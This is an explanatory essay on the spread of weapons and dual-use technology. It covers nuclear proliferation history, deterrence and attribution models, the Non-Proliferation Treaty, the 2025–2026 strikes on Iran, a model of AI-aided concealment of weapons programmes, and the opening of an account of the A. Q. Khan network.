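# How dangerous technology reaches unintended users, and whether a balance of power restrains its use

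## What spreads, who gets it, and what a balance of power is

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon, or of the means to make it, to those who did not have it before. The word is used mostly in nuclear policy. The United States built the first atomic bombs in 1945, the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and nine states have nuclear weapons today. Poison gas, shoulder-fired missiles, hacking tools and AI models have also spread, some of them much faster. Typically, a government or company developed a dangerous technology and meant to keep it or share it with a chosen few, but others later got it too.

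An unintended user is a state, group or person who obtains a technology against the wishes of those who developed or supplied it. Two things might limit the harm such users do. The technology may be so hard to acquire that few of them get it, or those who get it may hold back because they fear retaliation from somebody strong enough to hurt them. People often call that restraint a balance of power. The phrase covers two different ideas, and the difference matters a good deal when the user is a hacker or a sect rather than a state.

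### What can spread, and how

The things needed to make a nuclear weapon can spread separately. A country needs a design, enriched uranium or plutonium, equipment to produce and shape that material, and people with the skill to assemble the weapon. It could instead acquire a finished weapon and need none of these. With software, code can spread too, and it is both a design and a finished product because whoever has the file can run it.

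Dangerous technology spreads by different routes. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, spied for the Soviet Union and gave it documents. A. Q. Khan, who had worked on Pakistan's bomb, offered to sell Libya a complete production system, according to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (weapons of mass destruction). The US government published some information itself in the Smyth Report of 1945, its official account, which covered the uranium bomb at length and the plutonium bomb hardly at all. Theft is another route, and the most important one for software.

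Technology also spreads when people reinvent it independently, so secrecy about the basic design of nuclear weapons was never going to hold for long. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California picked three young physicists for their ignorance of nuclear weapons, gave them access only to unclassified technology, and asked for a credible bomb design. They produced one, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts.

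A chokepoint is an input that is hard to make, easy to watch and necessary for the technology. Enriched uranium is the standard example. Natural uranium contains very little of the isotope that a bomb needs, and separating it takes a large industrial plant. Dennis writes that after a year of operation, the wartime American plants had produced enough enriched uranium for only the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, and that a second uranium bomb would not have been ready before January 1946. Inspectors can look for such plants and measure their output, but they have no comparable way to track ideas.

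### Skill that does not fit in a document

Tacit knowledge is skill learned by practice and hard to pass on in writing. Michael Polanyi, the chemist who introduced the term, said "we can know more than we can tell." In the 1930s, physicists who wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, could read everything its inventor's group at Berkeley had published, but they often failed until they hired somebody from Berkeley.

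Bomb designers had the same experience. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used designers' recollections to argue that such skill is crucial to making the weapons. They later wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. According to Dennis, American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and the country had only about 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War.

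It is hard to tell how much a lack of this skill holds a programme back. The usual example is Livermore, whose first designers could read everything Los Alamos had written down but whose first two tests fizzled. One of them failed to knock over the tower that held the device. But the Livermore team had also chosen radically new designs and materials, which might well have failed in experienced hands. Soviet engineers had Fuchs's documents and still took four years, slightly longer than the original American project, but they were also building an entire nuclear industry, and nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the missing skill from that of the missing factories. The Pakistani case is better evidence, if press reports are right that China supplied blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Dennis judges that this help barely sped Pakistan up.

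MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, the world would, in a qualified sense, have uninvented the bomb. Dennis makes a weaker claim that fits the record better. He argues that a programme without tacit knowledge fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer, but that a determined state with time and money still succeeds, as North Korea did. A delay of several years gives outsiders time for diplomacy or sanctions.

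Skill does not stay tacit forever, though. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands." Manufacturers have since built that skill into a machine, so anyone who can buy the machine gets the skill with it.

### Why the cost of one more copy matters

Software is the extreme case of this. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes Spinardi and MacKenzie's definition of explicit, as opposed to tacit, knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and transfer in documents or computer files. A working program is explicit knowledge that also performs the task, so its user may need very little of the expertise required to write it.

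The marginal cost of a copy is the cost of making one more after the first. For a nuclear bomb it stays high, because the second bomb needs as much enriched uranium as the first. For a file it is close to zero. (Using the file can still be expensive. A large AI model needs costly chips to run.)

A single failure of control therefore matters more when the technology can be copied. Suppose that export controls stop nine out of ten illegal transfers. That would keep centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from most buyers, but a file that gets through once can be copied for the other nine buyers and everybody else. Theft of a file is also harder to detect than theft of a warhead, because the original stays where it was, and the owner may not notice for months. Recovering the thief's copy does little to show that the file is contained, because nobody knows how many other copies exist.

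### Three kinds of unintended user

Rival states are the users that governments usually have in mind. A rival has spies, money and factories, and can tolerate years of delay. It also has cities, an army and a government in a known location that an enemy can threaten.

A client state that gets technology or protection from a stronger patron may use it in ways the patron did not want, such as turning civilian help into a weapons programme or passing the goods to a third party. The patron has leverage over a client that it lacks over a rival, because it can cut off aid or spare parts. But it is often reluctant to use that leverage because it needs the client for something else.

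Private groups and individuals, such as terrorists, criminals and lone hackers, have the least money and the fewest engineers. High costs and the need for tacit knowledge keep most of them from getting nuclear weapons, but they can get technology that can be copied cheaply. They also have little that a foreign army could bomb.

### Balance of power

In its standard sense, a balance of power is a distribution of strength in which no state can dominate the others, because its rivals arm or ally against it. The best-known modern statement of the idea is *Theory of International Politics* (1979), by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. He argued that because states have no government above them, each must look after its own survival. When one grows strong enough to threaten the rest, they build up their own forces or join together, so a balance can form even if no state wants one.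 In the 1980s, the political scientist Stephen Walt amended this theory, arguing that states ally against whichever state looks threatening, even if it isn't the strongest. For example, more countries sided with the United States during the Cold War than with the weaker Soviet Union.

The theory is about states and domination. Waltz did not claim that a balance of power keeps the peace, and states have often gone to war to preserve one. A balance also does not ensure that no one will use a particular weapon. That requires deterrence, which means preventing an act by making the expected punishment outweigh the gain.

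Either can exist without the other. The two European alliances of 1914 were fairly evenly matched and went to war anyway. A small nuclear state can deter a far stronger one if it is sure it can destroy a few of the stronger state's cities. *Coexistence and Ideology*, a 1958 essay, noted that the phrase "balance of terror" was replacing "balance of power". Strategists used to compare what each side could mobilise for a long war, but that comparison became pointless once a few hydrogen bombs could paralyse a medium-sized country.

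In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay that Air & Space Forces Magazine reprinted in 1959, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter judged nuclear forces by how many weapons would survive a surprise attack. If an enemy can destroy 99% of 5,000 bombs on open airfields, only 50 are left, so 100 warheads on submarines that nobody can find are worth more. Strategists call the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack "second-strike capability". Some Americans thought that if 500 bombs were enough to devastate the Soviet Union, it hardly mattered whether the Soviets had 5,000, a view that the magazine's editor's note attacked as a facile way to save money.

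### When a threat deters

The basic condition fits on one line. Let B be what an actor would gain from an attack, p the chance that others identify and punish it, and C what the punishment would cost it. The threat deters a calculating actor when

B < p × C

If an attacker values the gain from an attack at B = 10 and the loss from punishment at C = 1,000, the probability of punishment, p, must be above 10/1,000, or 1%, to deter the attack. At 2%, the expected punishment is 20, which is more than the gain. At 0.5%, it is 5, and the attacker comes out ahead on average.

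| Attacker | B | p | C | p × C | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state whose missile launch everyone can see | 10 | 95% | 1,000 | 950 | Yes |
| A hacker who is almost impossible to trace | 10 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 | No |
| An attacker who expects to die anyway | 10 | 95% | 5 | 4.75 | No |

The numbers are invented, but they show the two ways the condition fails. When p is near zero, the punishment has to be very large. At p = 0.01% it would have to exceed 100,000, and at p = 0 no punishment is large enough. When C is near zero, the condition fails even if the detective work is perfect.

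People probably don't weigh the likelihood and severity of punishment equally either. NSI (2024), a research company, reviewed research on crime and ranked the likelihood of punishment as the strongest influence on behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity. If the same holds here, a 2% chance of ruin deters less than multiplying the two factors suggests. The evidence is about individuals who break rules, so it applies more directly to hackers than to governments.

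Schaub (2009) describes the actor as comparing defying a threat with complying with it. A defender can raise C through punishment or lower B through denial, since an attacker gains less against a patched computer or a good gas mask. The one-line condition above leaves out the chance q that the actor is punished even if it does nothing, because others wrongly blame it. Attacking is then worth B − p × C and holding back is worth −q × C, so the threat deters only when B < (p − q) × C. With p at 3% and q at zero, the numbers above give 30 against 10, and the threat works. If q rises to 2.5%, the right-hand side drops to 5 and the threat fails, because the actor is almost as likely to be punished if it holds back as if it attacks.

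### Attribution

Much of p depends on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defence, observed in 2010 that a computer virus, unlike a missile, generally doesn't come with a return address. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, sort the possible mistakes into false alarms, failures to detect an attack, and blaming the wrong attacker. US investigators made the last mistake in 1998, when intruders broke into military networks by way of Abu Dhabi while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

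In their model, one aggressive attacker also makes the others bolder. Suppose a defender has two equally likely suspects, so each attracts half the suspicion after an attack. If one triples its attacks, its share rises to 75% and the other's falls to 25%. If retaliation is proportional to suspicion, the quieter suspect's p halves from 1.6% to 0.8% without any change in its behavior, which in the example above is enough to turn a deterred actor into an attacker. Russian military hackers seem to have understood this in 2018, when, according to American authorities, they attacked the Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses.

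Baliga and colleagues also find that better detective work can weaken deterrence. Detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can have this effect, and so can requiring too much certainty about who was responsible. This result comes from a mathematical model, and the incidents illustrate it but don't test it. Still, it is a reason to doubt that every improvement in forensics will restore deterrence.

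### Three questions for each technology

A balance of power could easily speed the spread of weapons rather than slow it. If states arm to match their rivals, as Waltz argued, then one state's new weapon gives the next state a reason to acquire it, and balancing itself causes proliferation. Alliances tend to slow it, since a state that trusts a strong protector has less need of its own bomb.

A weapon going unused is weak evidence that a balance of power deterred its owner, because the owner may have considered it useless, illegal or repugnant. Better evidence comes from cases where the same owner faced some enemies who could retaliate with the same kind of weapon and others who could not.

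A balance of power can deter people who weigh a gain against a punishment, but it can't directly prevent accidents and leaks. A technician who misreads a radar screen or an employee who leaves a server open isn't making that calculation. Threats may still persuade owners to take more care, but they may also persuade them to keep weapons ready to fire at short notice, which makes accidents more likely. Waltz and the political scientist Scott Sagan spent years disputing whether nuclear rivals become more cautious or just more exposed to accidents.

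## How nuclear weapons spread to nine states and not to twenty-five

### From one state to nine

American analysts expected the US monopoly on the bomb to last longer than it did. A 1949 intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet weapon and 1950 as the earliest, as Carl Robichaud recounts in an essay for Asterisk. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. It was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb described in Fuchs's documents.

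| State | First test or weapon | Main rival or fear | Help from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Germany | British and refugee scientists |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | United States | Spies at Los Alamos |
| Britain | 1952 | Soviet Union | Wartime work with the Americans |
| France | 1960 | Soviet Union | Little |
| China | 1964 | United States | Soviet engineers, until 1960 |
| Israel | About 1967, no declared test | Arab neighbours | A French reactor |
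| India | 1974 | China | A Canadian reactor |
| Pakistan | 1998, but able to build one by the mid-1980s | India | Centrifuge designs taken from the Netherlands, and China |
| North Korea | 2006 | United States and South Korea | Soviet training and a research reactor |

Rivalry explains much of this order. The United States raced to build a bomb before Germany, which never came close to having one. Stalin then needed a bomb to match the American one. Mao Zedong's government started work on its own in 1955, after American officials had hinted at nuclear strikes during the Korean War and again over the Taiwan Strait. India lost a border war to China in 1962 and saw China test a bomb two years later. Pakistan lost its eastern half in a war with India in 1971. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto took power afterwards and within weeks told his scientists to build a bomb.

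Britain and France fit the pattern less well, because both had American protection. Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and British ministers did not want to depend on Washington for a weapon their scientists had helped invent. The United States had forced France out of Suez in 1956, and Charles de Gaulle doubted that any American president would risk New York to save Paris.

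Rivalry as an explanation also predicts more nuclear-armed states than exist. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are close to China, and West Germany faced the Soviet army for forty years, but none of them acquired its own nuclear weapons.

### Kennedy's forecast

At a press conference on 21 March 1963, President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world of 15, 20 or even 25 nuclear powers. He called this the "greatest possible danger and hazard." A month earlier his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a secret study listing eight states that might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. McNamara expected many more to follow, because the cost might fall by 50 to 80 per cent.

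Four of the eight countries built a bomb. China and Israel had one by the study's deadline, India tested one a year after it, and South Africa had its first device around the end of the decade. The other four, Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany, had the money and the engineers but did not build one. The study left out Pakistan and North Korea, two poor countries that later did. Industrial ability was a poor guide to which countries would want a bomb.

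Most people predicted the spread of nuclear weapons by looking at which countries were able to build them. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that every country with the physical ability to make atomic weapons had done so, though Canada, a partner in the wartime project, was arguably already an exception. The political scientist Moeed Yusuf later reviewed forecasts made between 1949 and 1964 and found that an overwhelming majority treated further spread as inevitable. Kennedy was arguing for a test ban and meant his figure as a warning of what would happen if governments did nothing, so it would be unfair to fault him because it didn't happen.

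### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory began an experiment with three inexperienced physicists to learn how much protection secrecy about bomb design provided. The experiment was named after the "Nth country problem". Analysts had talked of a "fourth country problem" until France became the fourth nuclear state, then changed "fourth" to "Nth" because nobody knew how many more there would be.

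Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025) show how the experiment worked. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, both with recent doctorates, started in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a weapon with a militarily significant yield. A small country had to be able to build a few of them, and having them had to noticeably affect its foreign relations. The designers could read the open literature and ask for unclassified help, including time on the laboratory's computers. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because an experienced designer's raised eyebrow could have revealed that they were on the right track.

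They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium inward. They knew that a uranium bomb of the Hiroshima type would have been quicker, but their imaginary country could afford only one of the two materials, and they expected plutonium to allow higher yields and better weapons later on. They also admitted that they found the plutonium bomb a more interesting problem. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that this was a scientist's choice and that a real government might have cared more about quick results.

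The experiment was meant to last a year but took three. By the end of 1965 the physicists had a complete first design, and in April 1967 they held a "hypothetical test", in which Livermore's staff worked out on paper what the device would do. The weapon was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck. Dobson recalled hearing from James Frank, a veteran designer on the staff, that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The team believed that the weapon needed no real test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

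The experiment is good but limited evidence that secrets don't matter. It tested explicit knowledge but barely tested tacit knowledge, because nobody machined a part or cast an explosive. Asked in a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also knew that a bomb could be built, which the scientists at Los Alamos did not know in 1943. Every state since 1945 has had that advantage, and classification rules can't remove it.

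The records also show that the physicists assumed a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, then about $10 million a year to run with a staff of several hundred. The plutonium was the major expense. Three people could do the design work, but supplying them with plutonium required an industry, which is much harder to hide than research in a library.

The US government still treats the design as worth protecting. Its reviewers blacked out most of the reports, including the list of public sources the physicists had read.

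### Why most states stopped short

Plutonium, like enriched uranium, is a chokepoint, because separating it chemically from used reactor fuel, known as reprocessing, needs a large plant or gives off detectable traces. A country can assemble the weapon in a small laboratory, so inspectors concentrate on the material. The difficulty of making the material slows poor countries for years, but it can't explain why rich ones hold back. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium and has no bomb, and Robichaud counts about two dozen countries that keep some ability to build one as a hedge.

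Many rich countries had extended deterrence instead, meaning a nuclear state's promise to defend them. The United States made such promises to its NATO allies, Japan and South Korea, but an ally that built a bomb risked losing this protection. South Korea, for example, started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after President Nixon had withdrawn an American division, and dropped it under American pressure in the mid-1970s. The Soviet Union gave its Eastern European allies less choice.

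The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It now has 191 members. The five members that had tested a weapon before 1967 may keep theirs but promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The rest promise never to acquire one, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. They also accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

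Inspectors originally checked only the sites and materials that a country declared, which works badly against a country that lies. Robichaud compares the early treaty to "a white picket fence". After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret programme in Iraq that they had mostly missed. The IAEA then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access but binds only the roughly 140 states that have accepted it. India's 1974 test did more to toughen the system. India had made its plutonium in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the exporting countries responded by agreeing on lists of equipment that they would sell only under inspection.

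Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the threat of sanctions has deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Pakistan and North Korea both built the bomb under sanctions, but counting only the cases where sanctions were imposed leaves out the countries that never began. From the late 1970s American law made sanctions close to automatic, so governments that depended on American trade or arms knew what they risked losing. Those that went ahead were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose. In a hypothetical case, 20 governments are tempted, fear of sanctions stops 16 of them, and sanctions stop one of the four that proceed. Counting only the imposed sanctions would give a success rate of 25%, although the policy had worked in 17 cases out of 20. Miller's evidence is a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000,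 with case studies of Taiwan and South Korea, and he finds that sanctions rarely halted programmes already under way.

Attacks on nuclear facilities have a mixed record. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Syria did not rebuild, though a civil war soon began there. Iraq may have become more dangerous. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that Iraq's programme had been drifting before the raid. Afterwards, it found, Saddam Hussein gave the programme far more money and people and had it secretly pursue uranium enrichment, the work that inspectors missed.

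But many governments didn't want a bomb very much. Sweden, which had no formal protector, pursued the idea seriously in the 1950s, but its officers came to think that a few warheads would use up the budget for conventional forces and make the country a target. Argentina and Brazil were rivals with uninspected nuclear plants, which they opened to each other around 1990. Robichaud thinks the norm against nuclear weapons may have mattered more than guarantees or controls. The norm's effect is hard to isolate, because a government that gives up a bomb for lack of money will usually say it did so on principle.

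### What the statistics can and can't settle

Two studies tried to separate these causes by comparing many countries. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) followed 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 and recorded when, if ever, each explored, pursued and acquired nuclear weapons. They used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state will take a step in a given year if it has not already done so. States were more likely to go nuclear if they had hostile neighbours and repeated military disputes, lacked a great-power protector, or traded little with the rest of the world. Growing richer raised the chance at first, but the effect weakened at higher incomes.

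Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007), in *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, analysed starting a weapons programme separately from possessing a bomb. Security threats and technical capacity helped to explain which states started programmes. NPT members were less likely to start one, but Jo and Gartzke found no sign that the treaty had reduced proliferation worldwide. One explanation is that governments with no interest in a bomb were the readiest to sign. If so, they would have held back anyway. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American arms-control group, would then be overstating the treaty's effect when it claims that the treaty and the institutions around it averted a world of 30 or 40 nuclear states.

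These estimates rest on very few events. By 2000 only nine states had acquired a bomb, counting South Africa and leaving out North Korea. Spread over roughly 6,000 country-years, that is a 0.15% chance per country per year. A condition that tripled the chance would raise it to 0.45%, or about 4% over a decade, so even a very large relative effect leaves any given country unlikely to build a bomb. With only nine cases, classifying one country differently can also change the estimates. Pakistan, for example, belonged to two American-sponsored alliances when Bhutto ordered its bomb programme, and it is unclear whether that counts as having a protector.

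Mark Bell (2015), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested whether the usual variables help predict cases not used to fit the statistical model, and found that most helped little. The direction of the findings on threats and protectors is still believable because it agrees with archival evidence from France, South Korea and Pakistan, but the exact sizes of the effects are much less reliable.

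### Rivals with a shared interest

The competition that pushed states towards the bomb also gave the United States and the Soviet Union a reason to cooperate. Neither wanted more nuclear states, because a new one could drag it into a war or defy its wishes. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) describes the nonproliferation regime as something like a cartel, in which each superpower restrained its own allies on the understanding that the other would do the same.

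A small example shows why that needed an agreement. Suppose a superpower gains 2 when its own allies arm, because they then cost less to defend, and loses 5 when its rival's allies arm.

| | Rival restrains its allies | Rival lets its allies arm |
|---|---|---|
| **It restrains its allies** | 0 | −5 |
| **It lets its allies arm** | 2 | −3 |

A superpower is better off letting its own allies arm, whatever its rival does. But if both superpowers do this, each gets a payoff of −3, whereas both would have got 0 under mutual restraint. Restraint therefore lasts only if each side can detect the other's cheating, which inspections make easier, and can respond by letting its own allies arm.

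The Soviet Union worried most about a West German bomb. In the early 1960s the United States was promoting a jointly crewed NATO nuclear fleet that would have given West Germany a share in running the weapons. Washington let the plan die, and negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty then moved quickly. The superpowers also cooperated in August 1977, after a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. Moscow had no influence in Pretoria, so it told Washington. American intelligence confirmed the find, and Western governments pressed South Africa to abandon the test.

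The arrangement failed where a superpower had lost its influence over a country or had a higher priority than stopping its weapons programme. In 1963 Kennedy had his envoy sound out Nikita Khrushchev about stopping China's programme, possibly by force. Khrushchev, who had already quarrelled with Mao, wasn't interested. In the 1980s the United States continued to aid Pakistan despite its enrichment plant because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

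So a balance between two superpowers did help limit the spread, because each protected the countries in its own camp and was strong enough to discipline them. That is not how a balance of power is usually thought to work. Countries outside both camps had the most freedom, and India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa were all outside, or nearly so.

### Two states that gave up the bomb

South Africa is the only state that built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. It made six, using uranium it had enriched itself, while it was fighting Cuban and Soviet-backed forces in Angola and had no protector. By 1989 the Cubans were leaving under an international agreement, the Cold War was winding down, and the new president, F. W. de Klerk, wanted to end his country's isolation. He ordered the weapons dismantled, South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and he told the world about the weapons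 in 1993. Some historians add that the white government did not want to leave a bomb to its successors. The case supports the view that demand matters most, because the supply of material and skill had not changed.

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine had the physicists and missile factories to eventually replace Moscow's controls with its own, but both Russia and the United States opposed this. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel, money and the Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. The last warheads left in 1996.

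Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Ukraine had given up a large stock of nuclear warheads that it could not fire, so the now common claim that they would have saved it is overstated. Russia's attacks still damaged non-proliferation. The Budapest Memorandum gave Ukraine assurances but no promise to fight on its behalf, and governments that once saw this difference as a legal technicality have reason to reconsider it.

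### What bombing achieved in Iran

Iran belongs to the NPT and says it doesn't want a bomb. Under a 2015 deal with six powers, it shipped nearly all its enriched uranium to Russia and accepted inspections "going far beyond usual" ones (Bunn 2026, *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*). President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%. PBS News reported that the IAEA put Iran's stock of this uranium at 440.9 kilograms, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

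Uranium enriched to 60% uranium-235 has already been through nearly all the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade, which is about 90%. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. That ratio falls to about 0.7 at 60% enrichment and about 0.1 at 90%.

Saboteurs had already tried to slow the programme, most famously with the Stuxnet computer worm. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the attack destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, but the Pentagon's intelligence agency at first estimated that they had set it back "maybe a few months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s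 Nuclear Program*.

A later American assessment falls in between. According to Middle East Eye's (2026) summary of a Reuters report, it estimated that Iran needed three to six months to make a bomb before the strikes and nine months to a year afterwards. Both estimates count from a decision to build one, so they don't predict when Iran will have a bomb. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. After more than two months of bombing, the estimate had not changed, partly because the new strikes concentrated on other targets. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst quoted by the Miami Herald, thought the uranium was probably in tunnels too deep for American bombs. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran*, Iran had stored most of it as gas in canisters about the size of a scuba tank, which aren't difficult to move.

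That delay came with a loss of knowledge about Iran's nuclear programme. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day, and they still haven't seen the plant. In November 2026 the agency admitted that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether the plant held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has kept inspectors out of every bombed site, and in the latest quarter they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

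The strikes made enrichment harder for Iran and left outsiders much less able to monitor it. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on what Iran's leaders now want, and two wars in nine months have hardly weakened the case for a deterrent. CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program* likewise concludes that rebuilding is "ultimately a political decision".

### The treaty and the alliances in 2026

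NPT members review the treaty about every five years. In May 2026 they failed to agree on a closing document for the third time in a row. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its inspected facilities (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). The five recognised nuclear powers did cooperate to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

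The conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005 also ended without agreement, and the treaty survived. The change in how the large powers behave is more worrying. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) points out that in 1985, with their arsenals near their peak, the United States and the Soviet Union set their quarrels aside to reach a consensus. In 2026 Russia pressed to delete a passage about North Korea's weapons, and Russia, China and Iran blocked even an agreement on procedure. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February. These events are consistent with the decay of the superpower cartel that may have held proliferation down.

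American allies meanwhile have doubts like de Gaulle's. South Korea's president said in 2023 that his country might have to build its own bomb, and in a 2025 Asan Institute poll about three quarters of South Koreans favoured one. Germany's leaders have asked France and Britain about nuclear protection, and France has announced an expansion of its forces. BASIC's *Broken Promises on Disarmament* (2026) names South Korea and Saudi Arabia as potential hedging states. The Saudi crown prince said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. South Korea, Germany and Saudi Arabia are not known to have weapons programmes. South Korea would also risk losing a great deal of trade by building a bomb, which is the restraint Miller describes, provided that Washington would still punish an ally for it.

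### Would AI help to hide a bomb programme?

Detection matters to all of this, since sanctions and attacks need something to aim at. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, built a model of the race between hiding a programme and finding it. They give concealment a score P and detection a score D. P starts at 20 and climbs along an S-shaped curve towards 120, because commercial AI and manufacturing tools keep improving. D starts at 50 and rises in jumps, because governments tend to upgrade inspections after a crisis. The chance of catching a secret programme is

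0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

When concealment is 10 points behind detection, inspectors catch 98% of programmes. They catch 55% when the two are level and only 12% when concealment is 10 points ahead. Because the detection rate falls so sharply, the result depends almost entirely on the year in which concealment (P) overtakes detection (D). Allison and Herzog assume one secret attempt every 20 years on average. After concealment overtakes detection, about 90% of attempts succeed, which adds about 0.045 undetected programmes a year.

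| Speed of AI progress | Inspections | P overtakes D after | Undetected programmes in 10 years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (doubling in 36 months) | As now | 6.3 years | 0.17 | 16% |
| Medium (25 months) | As now | 4.4 years | 0.26 | 23% |
| Fast (7 months) | As now | 1.1 years | 0.40 | 33% |
| Slow | Large early upgrades | Not within 10 years | 0.00 | 0% |
| Medium | Large early upgrades | 7.2 years | 0.13 | 12% |
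| Fast | Large early upgrades | 1.4 years | 0.39 | 32% |

Better inspections nearly remove the risk of an undetected programme if AI progress is slow, but hardly affect it if progress is fast. In another version, more states start secret programmes once they see that hiding them has become easy. The chance of at least one undetected programme under fast progress then rises to 76%, and large upgrades to inspections reduce it only to 59%.

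Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to structure the question, not as a forecast. Nobody has measured the starting values of 20 for concealment and 50 for detection, which help determine when the two cross. The fast case also assumes that the ability to hide a weapons programme doubles as quickly as AI capabilities do, which seems to overstate how much AI would help a proliferator. An AI model might replace some of the tacit knowledge that slowed earlier programmes, but a state would still have to obtain uranium, build centrifuges and run them somewhere for months. The ceiling on P is meant to account for such limits, but in the fast case concealment passes detection long before reaching it.

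Their policy advice depends less on the exact numbers. If concealment improves much faster than inspection, they expect more benefit from controls on the enabling technology, including AI model weights, and from security assurances that give states less reason to want a bomb.

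## The A. Q. Khan network: bomb technology for sale

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them to enrich uranium for Pakistan's bomb. From about 1987 he sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The sales are unusually well documented because Libya later opened its sites to inspectors and several of the sellers talked to investigators.

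### From the Netherlands to Pakistan

A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride, a gas, inside a metal cylinder called a rotor. The heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, leaving slightly more uranium-235 near the middle. One machine enriches the gas only a little, so a plant connects thousands of them in chains called cascades. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) notes that the rotors spin at about 300 metres per second, roughly the speed of sound, and that inexperienced engineers often struggle to keep them from crashing. Because of this difficulty, a design that already worked could save a country years of development.

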